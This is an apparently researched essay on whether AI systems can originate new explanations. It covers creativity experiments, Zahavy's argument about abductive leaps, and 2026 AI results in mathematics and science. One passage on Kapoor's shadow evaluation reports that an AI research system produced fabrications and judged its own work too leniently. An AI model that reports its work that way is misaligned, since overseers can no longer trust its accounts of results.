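McAuliffe reports that pairs of one person and GPT-4o listed about 12 uses for each object, compared with about 10 for pairs of two people. GPT-4o's ideas were about 13 words long, while people's were about three. The human–AI pairs at first appeared more original, but the advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for length, and their paper, *Creative or Uncreative Partner*, calls it illusory. This casts some doubt on earlier originality scores for chatbots that weren't corrected for length.

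People's own ideas were also less varied when they worked with GPT-4o. The distance between ideas grew during the session in both groups, but more consistently in the human pairs. One of the researchers, Clin Lai, suggested that people may have been less engaged with an AI partner, which would partly explain the result. GPT-4o was also among the non-reasoning models whose hypotheses Bao and colleagues found to be so alike. A reasoning model might be a better partner, but the experiment did not include one.

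*AI-AI co-creation outperforms human pairs in creative tasks* (2026) compared 1,212 solutions to three open-ended tasks. Pairs of AI agents scored higher for creativity than human pairs on all three tasks, and a single AI did so on two. Both this result and the main Penn State finding could easily be right, despite the apparent contradiction with the findings above, because the scores are for individual solutions and the Penn State finding was about how much ideas differed from one another.

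Cambridge Judge Business School's *How human-AI interaction becomes more creative* (2025) describes research in which people and AI became more creative together when they had instructions on how to develop ideas jointly, but not from doing more rounds alone.

### Ideas before and after someone tries them

A study by Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford found that experts judged AI research ideas more novel than human researchers' ideas. The AI was an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and it often repeated itself. *When LLMs Propose Research Ideas* reports that it generated 4,000 ideas, of which roughly 200 per topic remained after the researchers removed near-duplicates. Carrying the ideas out is a more demanding test than rating them.

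Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each a human or an AI idea to carry out. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the work and each wrote a short paper. Another 58 experts reviewed the results without knowing where the ideas came from. The table shows average scores out of 10 before and after the researchers carried out the ideas.

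| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas ended up scoring slightly lower than the human ideas on every measure, though with 43 projects this difference could be due to chance. Chance is much less likely to explain why the AI ideas' scores fell more steeply.

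Reviewers of the proposals had to guess how effective each idea would be, and they often assumed that the method would work. The second group of reviewers could see the experimental results. One of them gave an AI idea a low score because it did little better than prompting the model to show empathy. The fall in novelty scores is stranger, because Si and colleagues did not let anyone change the core method, so the ideas were as novel at the end as at the beginning. Apparently the first reviewers had overrated the AI ideas but not the human ones.

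Some AI ideas also called for more than the researchers carrying them out could deliver. One proposed having native speakers and cultural experts rate a model's output, and a reviewer of the idea singled out this evaluation as a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried out the idea used a language model as the judge instead, and a reviewer then criticised the lack of human evaluation. Researchers made this kind of change to six AI ideas and no human ones, but excluding those six did not change the conclusions.

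One AI idea proposed reducing a model's social biases by having it reframe questions through analogies. It scored 4.0 overall after execution, about the same as the average human idea. All the projects dealt with ways of prompting language models, so the results may not apply to other kinds of research. They show that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ideas had a weakness and that experts have trouble spotting it from a proposal.

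In a 2026 follow-up, Si and colleagues automated the execution of ideas about training language models. According to *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (2026), a search guided by the results could beat the baselines, but reinforcement learning on them could make the ideas less diverse. Feedback from experiments therefore helps with the problem of ideas that don't work, but it can make the lack of variety worse.

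Other recent studies also find that AI is better at carrying out research than at choosing what to study. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) found that AI-generated economics papers trailed human ones by 2.23 standard deviations in idea quality and by 0.90 in execution. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports on an experiment in which 900 AI agents in 35 laboratories produced more rigorous research than people but introduced far fewer new concepts.

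Sayash Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton tested a 2026 model, Claude Opus 4.8, in what they call a shadow evaluation. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* report, describes the method. The team took the research questions from two computer science papers and gave the AI system six days and $3,000 of computing to answer each. One task was to find a way to precisely control a chatbot's personality, and the other was to build a fault detector for a type of neural network. The researchers who wrote the papers gave the system's work 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6.

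The system was well engineered. It ran hundreds of experiments without getting stuck and caught its own fabrications. But it settled on a hypothesis too early and didn't go back when its method failed. It also reviewed its own work too leniently and kept narrowing its conclusions until they meant very little.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the judges had already answered the same questions in their own way. Bao and colleagues found that scientists favor ideas similar to their own, so these judges may have been harsh. The harness may also have caused some of the faults. Other experts thought it had too few guardrails and that a stricter one would fix some of the problems, and Kapoor's team is still working on it.

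## The argument that language models cannot originate new explanations

The research system that Kapoor's team tested settled on a hypothesis too early, and a stricter harness might fix that. But some researchers think the problem is more basic, and that no language model can originate a new explanation, however well it works out the consequences of old ones. In *LLMs can't jump*, Tom Zahavy (2026) of Google DeepMind argues this from the history of physics. He thinks a language model that knew what Albert Einstein knew could not have invented general relativity, the theory that explains gravity as the curvature of space and time.

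### Three kinds of inference

Zahavy takes his terms from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who sorted inferences by what the reasoner starts with. For example, the fuse in a flat might blow whenever the kettle and the heater are on together.

Deduction goes from a rule and a case to a result. You know that running the kettle and the heater together blows the fuse, you see both running, and you conclude that the lights will go out. Induction goes from cases and results to a rule. The lights have gone out on five evenings when both appliances were on, so you infer that the two together blow the fuse. Abduction goes from a rule and a surprising result to a case. You come home to a dark flat, remember the fuse, and guess that somebody had the kettle and the heater on. Only deduction guarantees its conclusion. In the last example, a power cut could also explain the dark flat.

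Abduction can also propose a new rule. If the lights go out on rainy nights when nobody is home, you might guess that water is getting into the wiring. Zahavy's definition covers both kinds of guess, but they are not equally hard. Doctors and mechanics mostly choose among causes they already know. Language models make guesses like that every day, but Zahavy's argument is about new premises for a whole science.

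Einstein sketched his own view of discovery in a letter to his friend Maurice Solovine. Sense experience leads by a jump to axioms, and logic leads from the axioms to consequences that experience can check. Zahavy's argument about the jump has four premises:

1. Einstein had too little anomalous data for general relativity to be a compression of observations.
2. Deduction could not supply the theory's axioms, so it needed an abductive leap.
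3. The leap came from imagined bodily experience.
4. Language models cannot simulate such experience.

He concludes that they are "structurally incapable" of the leap.

### Too little data to compress

The first premise is aimed at a theory by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who treats discovery as the search for a short program that reproduces many observations. Pre-training rewards something similar, because finding regularities in text helps a network predict it.

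When Einstein began work on gravity in 1907, Newton's laws fitted almost every measurement. The only known anomaly was a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had blamed on an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. Arthur Eddington didn't measure starlight bending near the sun until years after the theory. A system that learned by reducing its errors would have had almost no error to reduce, and Zahavy suspects it would have explained the drift by adding Vulcan rather than by curving space.

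Plentiful data doesn't guarantee that a model will find the right law either. Vafa, Mullainathan and colleagues gave a model of orbital mechanics several simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws. According to *Science and Technology Daily* (2026), a Chinese newspaper, the model produced a different law of gravity for each system, and all of them were wrong. But this was a specialised model, and the researchers drew a more modest conclusion than Zahavy does. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa says they were asking whether AI had so far moved from good predictions to world models, not whether it could.

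The first premise is well supported by the history, but it concerns only errors in data. Einstein also had a theoretical anomaly. Newton's gravity acts at a distance, while Maxwell's electromagnetism works through fields that fill space, and Einstein found this division unacceptable. Zahavy accepts that a language model could find such contradictions in the scientific literature, much as it finds bugs in code.

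### What deduction could have supplied

Zahavy grants that language models can perform deduction, and he counts proposing a field theory of gravity by imitating Maxwell's equations as deduction. He doubts, though, that anything would have led a model to try it. That step is an analogy from electromagnetism to gravity, so on his account, language models can map one branch of physics onto another.

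Zahavy also thinks a model might have saved Einstein some time. In 1913, Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came very close to the right equations but rejected them because they wrongly concluded that the equations did not reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak. Einstein needed two more years to correct the mistake. A system that methodically dropped one assumption after another could have found it. Zahavy considers it plausible that a language model given Einstein's 1915 assumptions could derive the rest of the theory, but deduction cannot produce the premises it starts from.

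*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) summarises Yong Zheng-Xin's objection, from an August 2026 blog post, that Einstein's route to general relativity was not the only one. The physicist Richard Feynman later started from special relativity and quantum field theory, treated gravity as the effect of a massless particle called the graviton, and reached the same equations by largely deductive steps.

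This objection is weaker than it sounds. Quantum field theory did not exist in 1915, and Feynman knew which equations he was trying to reach. Someone also had to suppose that a particle carries gravity, which is itself a new premise. Feynman's derivation shows that a physicist can reach general relativity without imagining a fall, which counts against the third premise. It does not count against the second, although that premise is nearly true by definition.

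### Whether the leap needs a body

Einstein's "happiest thought", as he called it, was that someone falling off a roof feels no gravity. He also imagined a physicist in a closed lift that accelerates steadily through empty space. If the physicist lets go of a hammer and a feather, the floor comes up to meet both at the same moment, so they seem to fall together. On Earth, if we ignore the air, they really do fall together, for a reason that Newton's equations express as

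mᵢ·a = m₉·g

Here mᵢ is an object's inertial mass (its resistance to acceleration), m₉ is its gravitational mass (how strongly gravity pulls it), a is its acceleration and g is the strength of gravity. Experiments had shown that the two masses are equal to within about one part in a billion, so they cancel and everything falls at the same rate. Newton's theory does not explain why they are equal. Einstein proposed that gravity and acceleration are locally the same thing, which is called the equivalence principle.

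Zahavy calls this manipulative abduction, a term from the philosopher Lorenzo Magnani for forming hypotheses by acting on something, in this case an imagined scene. Zahavy thinks language models use the vocabulary of physics without access to what the words refer to. He suggests giving AI a world model, a physically consistent simulation in which it can intervene, for instance by cutting the lift's cable.

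However, working out what happens in the lift does not require a body. Newton's laws already predict it, and a language model that writes code can simulate it. The difficult part was deciding that two situations that look the same from inside are the same.

Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body?*, argues that this kind of step, which he calls identity abduction, requires no body. Identity abduction is the hypothesis that two apparently different structures are the same object under an explicit correspondence. The correspondence counts only if it does not come from the prompt, states which part matches which, and has a consequence that someone can check. The check must come after the guess.

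His example dates from July 10, 2026. Claude Fable 5 received a diagram of a model of gravitational-wave memory, the lasting displacement that gravitational waves leave behind. Claude was told to search the web for similar-looking images and check their sources for possible improvements to the model. It noticed that one panel followed a drawing convention from maps of weak lensing, the slight distortion of distant galaxies' images by matter in front of them. It then proposed that the mathematics of the two fields was equivalent.

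The calculations support this. Both fields split a pattern on a sphere into components, which ℓ numbers from coarse to fine, and multiply each by

(ℓ − 1) · ℓ · (ℓ + 1) · (ℓ + 2)

apart from a constant factor of a half. This is 24 when ℓ is 2, and zero when ℓ is 0 or 1, so both lose the same two coarsest components.

The connection was a leap because nobody had mentioned lensing, but a person had told Claude to look for similar pictures, and text in the diagram may have helped. The first checks came from the same workflow as the hypothesis, and nobody has repeated them independently. Farmer searched for an earlier statement of the equivalence and found none, though one may exist. He claims only that one genuine case is enough to refute the view that no language model can originate a new explanation. To find out how often models can make such connections, he has designed a test of 30 diagrams,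 including decoys that look alike but differ in structure. The test has no results yet.

Balani and Panda have a cleaner historical counterexample in Max Planck. Classical physics gave every frequency of radiation inside a hot body the same average energy, kT, where T is the temperature and k is a constant. Since the number of possible vibrations grows without limit as the frequency rises, the total energy came out infinite. In 1900, Planck supposed that matter exchanges energy only in packets of size hν, where ν is the frequency and h is a new constant. The average energy then becomes

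hν / (e^(hν/kT) − 1)

When hν is a tenth of kT, the average energy is about 95 percent of the classical value. When hν is ten times kT, it is about 0.05 percent, so the high frequencies contribute almost nothing and the total energy is finite. Planck reached this result without imagining any bodily experience, by borrowing a method that Ludwig Boltzmann had used to count the arrangements of atoms.

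Zahavy relaxes the third premise near the end of his paper by suggesting that other strong convictions, such as Kepler's mystical belief in the importance of the sun, could take the place of physical sensation. If a conviction like that is enough, a body isn't necessary.

Zahavy also writes that the ARC grid puzzles test the explanatory half of abduction, because a solver has too few examples for induction and no instructions to deduce from. The best AI systems now solve most of those puzzles, so by his description they can make some abductive leaps. His argument therefore depends on the claim that they lack physical imagination.

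### Must a mistake cost energy?

Where Zahavy says language models lack a body, Balani and Panda say they lack a physical penalty for error. They argue that a system can produce a new axiom only if larger errors make it use more energy, so that a bad rule eventually takes too much energy to keep. In symbols, the condition is ∂E/∂ε > 0, where E is the energy an operation uses and ε is the size of the error. A language model uses no more energy for a false answer than for a true one, so it fails the condition.

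The evidence for this argument comes from tests by Ahmed Gamal Eldin on three Llama models. The largest answered every question about established results correctly, but only 17 percent of those that took it far beyond its training. Its uncertainty about the next token, measured as entropy, was almost identical in both cases. This is a weakness, because a user can't tell from that measure when a question is beyond the model's ability. But none of the three was a reasoning model, and poor calibration doesn't show that a model is unable to drop a rule.

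The history doesn't fit the theory very well either. The infinite energy was a result on paper and did Planck no physical harm. Boltzmann did suffer for defending atoms, but the harm was to his career and his spirits. Planck's "act of desperation" was also less a response to the infinity than Balani and Panda suggest, because he already had a formula that matched the measurements and was looking for a theory to explain it. The name "ultraviolet catastrophe" dates only from 1911.

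Frieder's ARC agents, which reject a guess about a game's rules when a move contradicts it, are a further difficulty for the theory. The contradiction affects what they do next because it becomes part of their input, with no energy penalty for the error. This shows that a system can revise rules without meeting the theory's criterion, though it doesn't refute the criterion outright, because game rules are much less fundamental than axioms of physics. Balani and Panda propose testing hardware whose energy use rises with its errors, but they have not done so.

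### Explanations that models may have borrowed

According to Balani and Panda, Luciano Floridi and colleagues hold that language models have a "stochastic core" and only an "abductive appearance". On this view, a good hypothesis from a model doesn't show that it can originate explanations. The training text is full of theories and arguments that people have already worked out, and a model can recombine them without noticing anything surprising or constructing an explanation for it.

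The objection is a fair warning about individual examples, including Farmer's. It is hard to test as a general claim, because any successful hypothesis could be dismissed as only appearing to be new. Human physicists also learn from other people's explanations, and Planck recombined Boltzmann's. The objection is still useful for designing tests, since a convincing test must use an explanation that was not in the training text.

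### A puzzle with the obvious answer ruled out

Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, tried to define the jump precisely enough to measure it. They divide it into four steps. The first is to find a solver's default way of completing partial data, and the second is to see whether the solver abandons that default when the rules exclude it. The third is to check whether the new structure agrees with later observations, and the fourth is to see how one jump affects the next. They measured the first two.

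In their simplest puzzle, one arrow leads from a set a to a hidden set b, and another leads from b to a set c. Both a and c have one member. With no other information, the natural answer is that b has one member too, and the researchers use category theory to define this default exactly. They then add the rules that b has at most three members and that some operation on b moves at least one member, undoes itself when repeated, and leaves alone the member that a points to.

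The operation has to leave one member of b in place and swap two others, so b now has three members. A solver picking at random from the possible completions would be right 12 percent of the time, and in the largest puzzles less than once in a billion tries.

Shi and colleagues tested 14 models. The table shows results for some of them on the original set of puzzles.

| Model | Gave the default without the extra rules (%) | Correct with the extra rules (%) |
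|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 98 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna Pro | 97 | 95 |
| Qwen3 32B | 76 | 97 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64 | 71 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8 | 1 |

Across all the experiments, the models gave the excluded default once in 13,300 answers. Llama and another model that answered without written reasoning nearly always failed, but they broke the rules in other ways. Several reasoning models ran out of space before they finished. When the researchers gave four of them 50% more space, correct answers roughly doubled, from 177 to 353 out of 432.

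These results refute the idea that a language model can only give the most familiar answer. They are much weaker evidence against Zahavy's claim. The rules leave only one possible structure, so finding it is closer to deduction than to abduction in Peirce's sense, and Zahavy already accepts that models can do deduction. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they supplied both the rules and the form of the answer. Einstein, by contrast, had to come up with the equivalence principle before he could work out what it ruled out.

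### Training a model that stops at 1911

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a much harder test at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that he would train an AI system only on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis would consider a system that succeeded to be artificial general intelligence.

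A 1911 cutoff is a poor choice for settling the dispute with Zahavy. Einstein conceived and published the equivalence principle in 1907, so a complete library from 1911 would contain the premise that language models supposedly can't originate. Passing the test would still be extraordinary, but Zahavy could say that the model had deduced the theory from Einstein's own starting point. To test whether a model can make the leap to that premise, the training text would have to stop before the end of 1907.

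*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that telling a current model to ignore knowledge from after a given date does not reliably work, especially when that knowledge is only indirectly related to the question. Researchers therefore train new models on old text. One of the largest, Talkie, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930, including newspapers, patents and scientific journals. Its developers avoided modern AI tools for reading scanned pages because these can insert present-day facts into old text.

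Even so, later knowledge can leak into the training data. *Science and Technology Daily* describes a model with a 1930 cut-off that could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for leaks with 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. One check measures how surprising the description of each event is to the model, since events after the cut-off should be more surprising. The other tests whether the model can recall the event. If it can recall events after the cut-off, it was probably trained on later text. These checks are useful for wars and elections, but they could miss a scientific idea that leaked in through a modern preface or a wrongly dated textbook.

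So far the results for physics are poor. An independent researcher trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900, hoping it would arrive at quantum mechanics and relativity. For the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, it once suggested that light breaks up into separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. But it usually failed, producing plausible prose in the style of the period without connecting the phenomena.

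This is only weak evidence for Zahavy's argument. The researcher supplied the lift thought experiment, so on that question the model already had the imagined scene that was supposed to be the hard part, and it still made no progress. One model's failure to reason well from a hint is little evidence about whether a stronger model could do without the hint. The surviving old text is also a small fraction of what today's best models train on, and nobody has yet built a historical model with comparable abilities.

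A better experiment would give a capable model, with a verified training cut-off before 1907, two tasks in separate runs. The first would supply the equivalence principle and ask the model to derive consequences such as the bending of light. The second would supply only the physics of the time and ask it to look for problems. If the model succeeded at the first task but repeatedly failed to find the principle in the second, that would support the claim that language models cannot make the leap. If adding a physical simulator then enabled it to find the principle, that would also support Zahavy's explanation.

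Zahavy's conclusion would be false if the model proposed the principle unaided and derived a correct prediction from it. A present-day model could also refute it by proposing, on its own, a new physical premise that experiments later confirmed. AI proofs in mathematics are less decisive because he designed his argument for the physical sciences. For now, his first two premises explain well why general relativity was so hard to find, but the third and fourth don't establish that a language model could never have found it.

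## AI discoveries in mathematics and science

In 2026, AI systems solved several famous open problems in mathematics. The systems can't have memorised answers that nobody knew, so these results are better evidence of originality than puzzle scores or ratings of ideas. A correct proof may push a known method further, bring in a tool from a distant field, or introduce a new concept. Bringing in a tool from a distant field would be a leap like the one from the fortress to the tumour, while introducing a new concept would come closest to originating new premises, which Zahavy thinks language models can't do.

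### Points one unit apart

Mathematicians have explained one of these results especially well. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős. In 1946, Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives nearly 2n.

Erdős did better by shrinking the grid. On a grid of whole numbers, a point has 4 neighbours at distance 1 but 12 at distance 5, because 3² + 4² = 5² adds eight slanting directions to the four along the grid lines. If we shrink the grid to a fifth of its size, those 12 neighbours are one unit away. At distance √325, a point has 24 neighbours. With well-chosen distances, the number of pairs one unit apart grows slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement of points could make it grow as fast as n^(1+ε) for any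 fixed ε above zero.

The model found arrangements that do keep up. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, give a shorter version of its proof, which treats each grid point as a complex number, such as 3 + 4i. The step from a point to its neighbour in the shrunken grid is then a number of size 1, such as (3 + 4i)/5. That number comes from the factors of 5:

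5 = (2 + i)(2 − i)  and  (2 + i)/(2 − i) = (3 + 4i)/5

For every prime that splits into a pair of factors like this, we can choose either factor, and more choices give more steps of size 1. Erdős got more choices by using more primes in the same number system, while the model used the same primes in an endless sequence of larger number systems, called number fields, where each prime splits into more and more pairs. The points then lie in a space of many dimensions, and the proof projects them onto a plane while keeping the unit distances.

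ε does not shrink because each extra pair multiplies both the number of points and the number of neighbours per point. Suppose, with made-up figures, that it multiplies the points by 1,000 and the neighbours per point by 2. Since 2 is about 1,000^0.1, a set of n points always has around n^0.1 neighbours per point, and so roughly n^1.1 neighbouring pairs. The real ε is tiny, about 6 × 10^−38 in the version by Alon and colleagues, but any fixed positive ε refutes the conjecture.

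Most sequences of growing number fields would spread the points too thinly for this to work. Number theorists already knew of sequences that avoid this problem, called class field towers, and had used them to design error-correcting codes and pack spheres. So the decisive tool came from a different part of mathematics, and nobody told the model to look there. The model's written reasoning covers many ideas, mostly for disproving the conjecture, and includes the sentence "Number fields deserve a closer look."

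This leap was shorter than one from pure geometry to number theory, because Erdős's grid already relied on facts about primes. Thomas Bloom, one of the paper's authors, calls the new construction a natural but highly non-trivial generalisation of the old one. He thinks people missed it because it was unlikely that a good mathematician would spend a lot of time on the problem, try to disprove something Erdős firmly believed, expect other number fields to help, and also know enough about class field towers.

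Will Sawin points out that the most natural first step, replacing Erdős's number system with a single larger one, gives exactly Erdős's old result, so the approach looks unpromising. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample himself and thought of letting the fields grow, but he found the idea "very scary" because such constructions are hard to keep track of and often fail.

Melanie Matchett Wood believes the experts who wrote the paper could have found the counterexample about as quickly if someone had brought them together to look for one. She may well be right, but being told to look for a counterexample alongside number theorists is a large hint, and Gick and Holyoak's students also did well once they had a hint.

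### Ripples that take over the flow

The blowup results for fluids are a clearer case of pushing a known method further. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. According to Quanta Magazine, mathematicians did not know whether a well-behaved flow could develop a blowup, a point where the fluid moves infinitely fast.

Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a way of building blowups. The mathematician Terence Tao described it in a post on the day of the first announcements (Tao, 2026). The method starts with a smooth flow and adds a small, fine ripple in one place. The flow amplifies the ripple exponentially, while the ripple barely affects the flow. Once the ripple dominates, it amplifies an even finer ripple, and so on. If each stage took half as long as the one before, infinitely many stages would together take only twice as long as the first.

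Earlier blowup results needed an outside force that pushed the fluid irregularly. In September 2026, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic published blowups with a smooth force for three sets of equations, including the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. According to Tao, their arguments contain significant AI input. About 12 hours later, OpenAI announced a blowup for the Navier–Stokes equations, also with a smooth force. Live Science reported that month that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours.

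Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work, and says the prompts Buckmaster had typed into its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that rumours about the proof's origins were circulating among mathematicians before the announcement.

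The published evidence doesn't settle the dispute, which matters for more than credit. The basic method was already in print, but choosing a method that will work is a large part of solving a problem like this. If OpenAI's staff knew that this method was close to succeeding, they could have given the agents a valuable hint. Otherwise, the agents chose it without that hint.

On November 20, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof of blowup for the Navier–Stokes equations with no outside force, and with Matei Coiculescu they did the same for the Euler equations. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) describes heavy use of AI in both proofs.

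### The Riemann hypothesis

On the same day, Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), a simple formula estimates how many primes are below any given number. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed a much tighter limit on how far the true count can differ from such an estimate.

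The proof draws on an old analogy between whole numbers and polynomials. Mathematicians proved a version of the hypothesis for polynomials long ago. One method, which goes back to Sergei Stepanov, counts the solutions of an equation by building a polynomial that is zero many times over at every solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if it is zero ten times over at each solution, there can be at most ten solutions. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of "ten times over", so the argument is hard to adapt to them.

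Alpöge says that he steered the search from a toy problem towards a setting where the analogy might work. There, he and Claude replaced the repeated zeros with a chain of operations called theta lifts, each of which turns one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude suggested that for primes up to x, the chain should have about √x links, a length that Alpöge expects will astonish other mathematicians. According to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the chain helps to establish an upper limit on a weighted sum over the primes, and a violation of the hypothesis would affect that sum in a way the limit rules out, so there can be no violation.

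In this case, a person chose the source of the analogy and Claude did much of the mapping, including a step the person had not foreseen. This account of who did what is Alpöge's own, and he admits that he has not yet mastered all the mathematics in the proof.

The proof is correct. Alpöge released it in 175,187 files containing about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that two independent checking programs found no errors. People are far from fully understanding the proof. Rubinstein's own guide runs to 265 pages and reduces the central inequality to 13 statements that it doesn't prove.

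It is therefore too early to say whether the proof contains a new concept. Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, it needed no new kind of mathematics. He recalls that in March Tao expected such a problem to need either a new kind of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before. In October, five weeks before the announcement, Tao still thought the problem was beyond current AI.

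Zador also mapped five Lean proofs onto 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof covered 12 fields, and 29 percent of the links between its steps joined two different fields. Both figures were higher than those for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and three human proofs, including that of Fermat's Last Theorem. This weakly supports the view that the Riemann proof joins distant fields. Zador says he is not a mathematician, and his software sorted the steps automatically, largely by the names of files and results. A count of links also doesn't show whether a connection is surprising or just a routine use of a standard theorem.

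### Four routes to a new idea

Such results may be better classified by how they were reached than by how impressive they are. In *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, Gangloff (2026) takes up Zahavy's question about where new premises come from, but doubts that there is a single kind of jump. He describes four routes by which mathematicians have reached new ideas, and thinks skill in one probably doesn't carry over to the others.

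| Route | Historical example | Within reach of current AI, according to Gangloff |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexive: making a mathematical practice an object of study | Alan Turing's model of a clerk following rules | No |
| Analogical: importing an idea from science | Entropy, from physics to abstract systems that change over time | Perhaps, if models can experiment in simulated worlds |
| Problem-driven: creating what a problem needs | Évariste Galois's use of groups to explain which equations have solutions of a certain form | Examples and counterexamples, but not new theories |
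| Bridging: connecting distant fields | Links between algebraic and geometric descriptions of knots | Only where the means of connecting them already exist |

In 2021, a machine-learning model found a strong correlation between algebraic and geometric quantities that mathematicians could already compute for knots. A human mathematician then had to construct the theorem that explained it. Gangloff thinks AI can find correlations of this kind but can't build the mathematics needed to explain them.

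Gangloff also separates conjectures by motive. Some start from a pattern somebody noticed, and others are claims somebody wants to be true because they would imply another result. Gerhard Frey, for example, built a curve out of a hypothetical counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, and the theorem would follow if no such curve could exist. Gangloff argues that AI can work backwards from a goal through known steps, but that nobody could have found Frey's curve by searching a list, because no list existed until Frey thought of the curve.

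The unit distance result fits his scheme well because it is a counterexample and connects two fields using towers that number theorists had already built. The fluid blowups are also problem-driven constructions, made with an existing method. The Riemann proof is harder to classify. It covers every case instead of producing one example, and its chain of theta lifts looks like the kind of missing machinery he thought AI could not build.

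This doesn't refute him outright, because the pattern he relied on concerned results where the AI chose what to look for, and Alpöge chose both the problem and the general approach. Gangloff's test for a new concept also works only in hindsight. Under that test, a counterexample tends to be long and specific to its problem, while a new concept is short and lets people prove results that nobody could prove before. *The next Fourier transform* (2026) sets a similar standard, under which a conceptual revolution has to lastingly reorganise the relations among many problems. Nobody can apply either test while people are still learning to read the proof.

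Gangloff's explanation is the weakest part of his argument. He suggests that language models can't invent a new type of object because they recombine known moves, but he accepts that this is a conjecture and that every new definition is built from existing pieces. Some experts already see more than recombination in AI results. When Claude made progress in August on the equation that governs the distribution of primes, James Maynard of Oxford told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea", which the result seemed to provide.

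### A virus with a borrowed tail

Laboratory science has fewer clear cases, because confirming a hypothesis takes experiments. One of the best known involves Google's Co-Scientist, a group of AI agents that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years studying pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria in shells like those of viruses. These shells lack the tails they need to get into a cell. The team wanted to know how the same pieces of DNA had reached so many species of bacteria.

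Their experiments had shown that the shells pick up tails from different viruses, each suited to different bacteria. They had not yet published this result when they asked Co-Scientist the question in early 2025. Within two days, it ranked the same explanation first among its hypotheses.

People chose the question, wrote the background and did all the experiments. They also gave the system their 2023 paper, which reported that these shells take tails from viruses. Co-Scientist only had to infer that the tails could come from viruses of different species. This was a useful abduction, but the explanation was close to the facts the system had been given and didn't require an idea from a distant field.

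### Has search replaced insight?

The Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers was relieved to learn that OpenAI's model had disproved the unit distance conjecture instead of proving it. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things until it got lucky, whereas a proof would probably have needed a major new idea.

In August, Gowers (2026) developed this into a more general account in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* Nearly all the most famous AI results up to then were examples or counterexamples. He doubts that models have any special talent for finding these, since mathematicians need to find examples in almost every proof. He thinks models do well where wide knowledge and a huge number of attempts help, while people still have an advantage where the possibilities branch so often that a solver has to recognise and abandon bad directions early.

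The Jacobian conjecture is an example of a problem that suits search. It concerns polynomial rules that move every point in space to a new position. The conjecture said that any such rule can be undone if it changes volumes by the same non-zero factor everywhere. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Alpöge had presented a rule with a constant factor of −2 that sends three different points to the same place, so it cannot be undone. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, an essay on such results, says that the rule was quick to check but hard to find among so many possibilities. Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem, told Fortune that current models give mathematicians the "how" without the "why".

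Search alone can't explain these results, although Zador compares the Riemann proof to Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 by searching further ahead than any person could. Suppose a proof has 50 steps with ten plausible choices at each, which makes 10^50 possible paths. If 10,000 agents each tried a thousand paths a second for 88 hours, they would cover only about 3 × 10^12 of them. The system must therefore have some way of choosing which paths to try. Arul Shankar, who read the reasoning behind the unit distance proof, noticed that the model went through ideas quickly until it reached the crucial one, then worked on it methodically. He credits the model with original and ingenious ideas.

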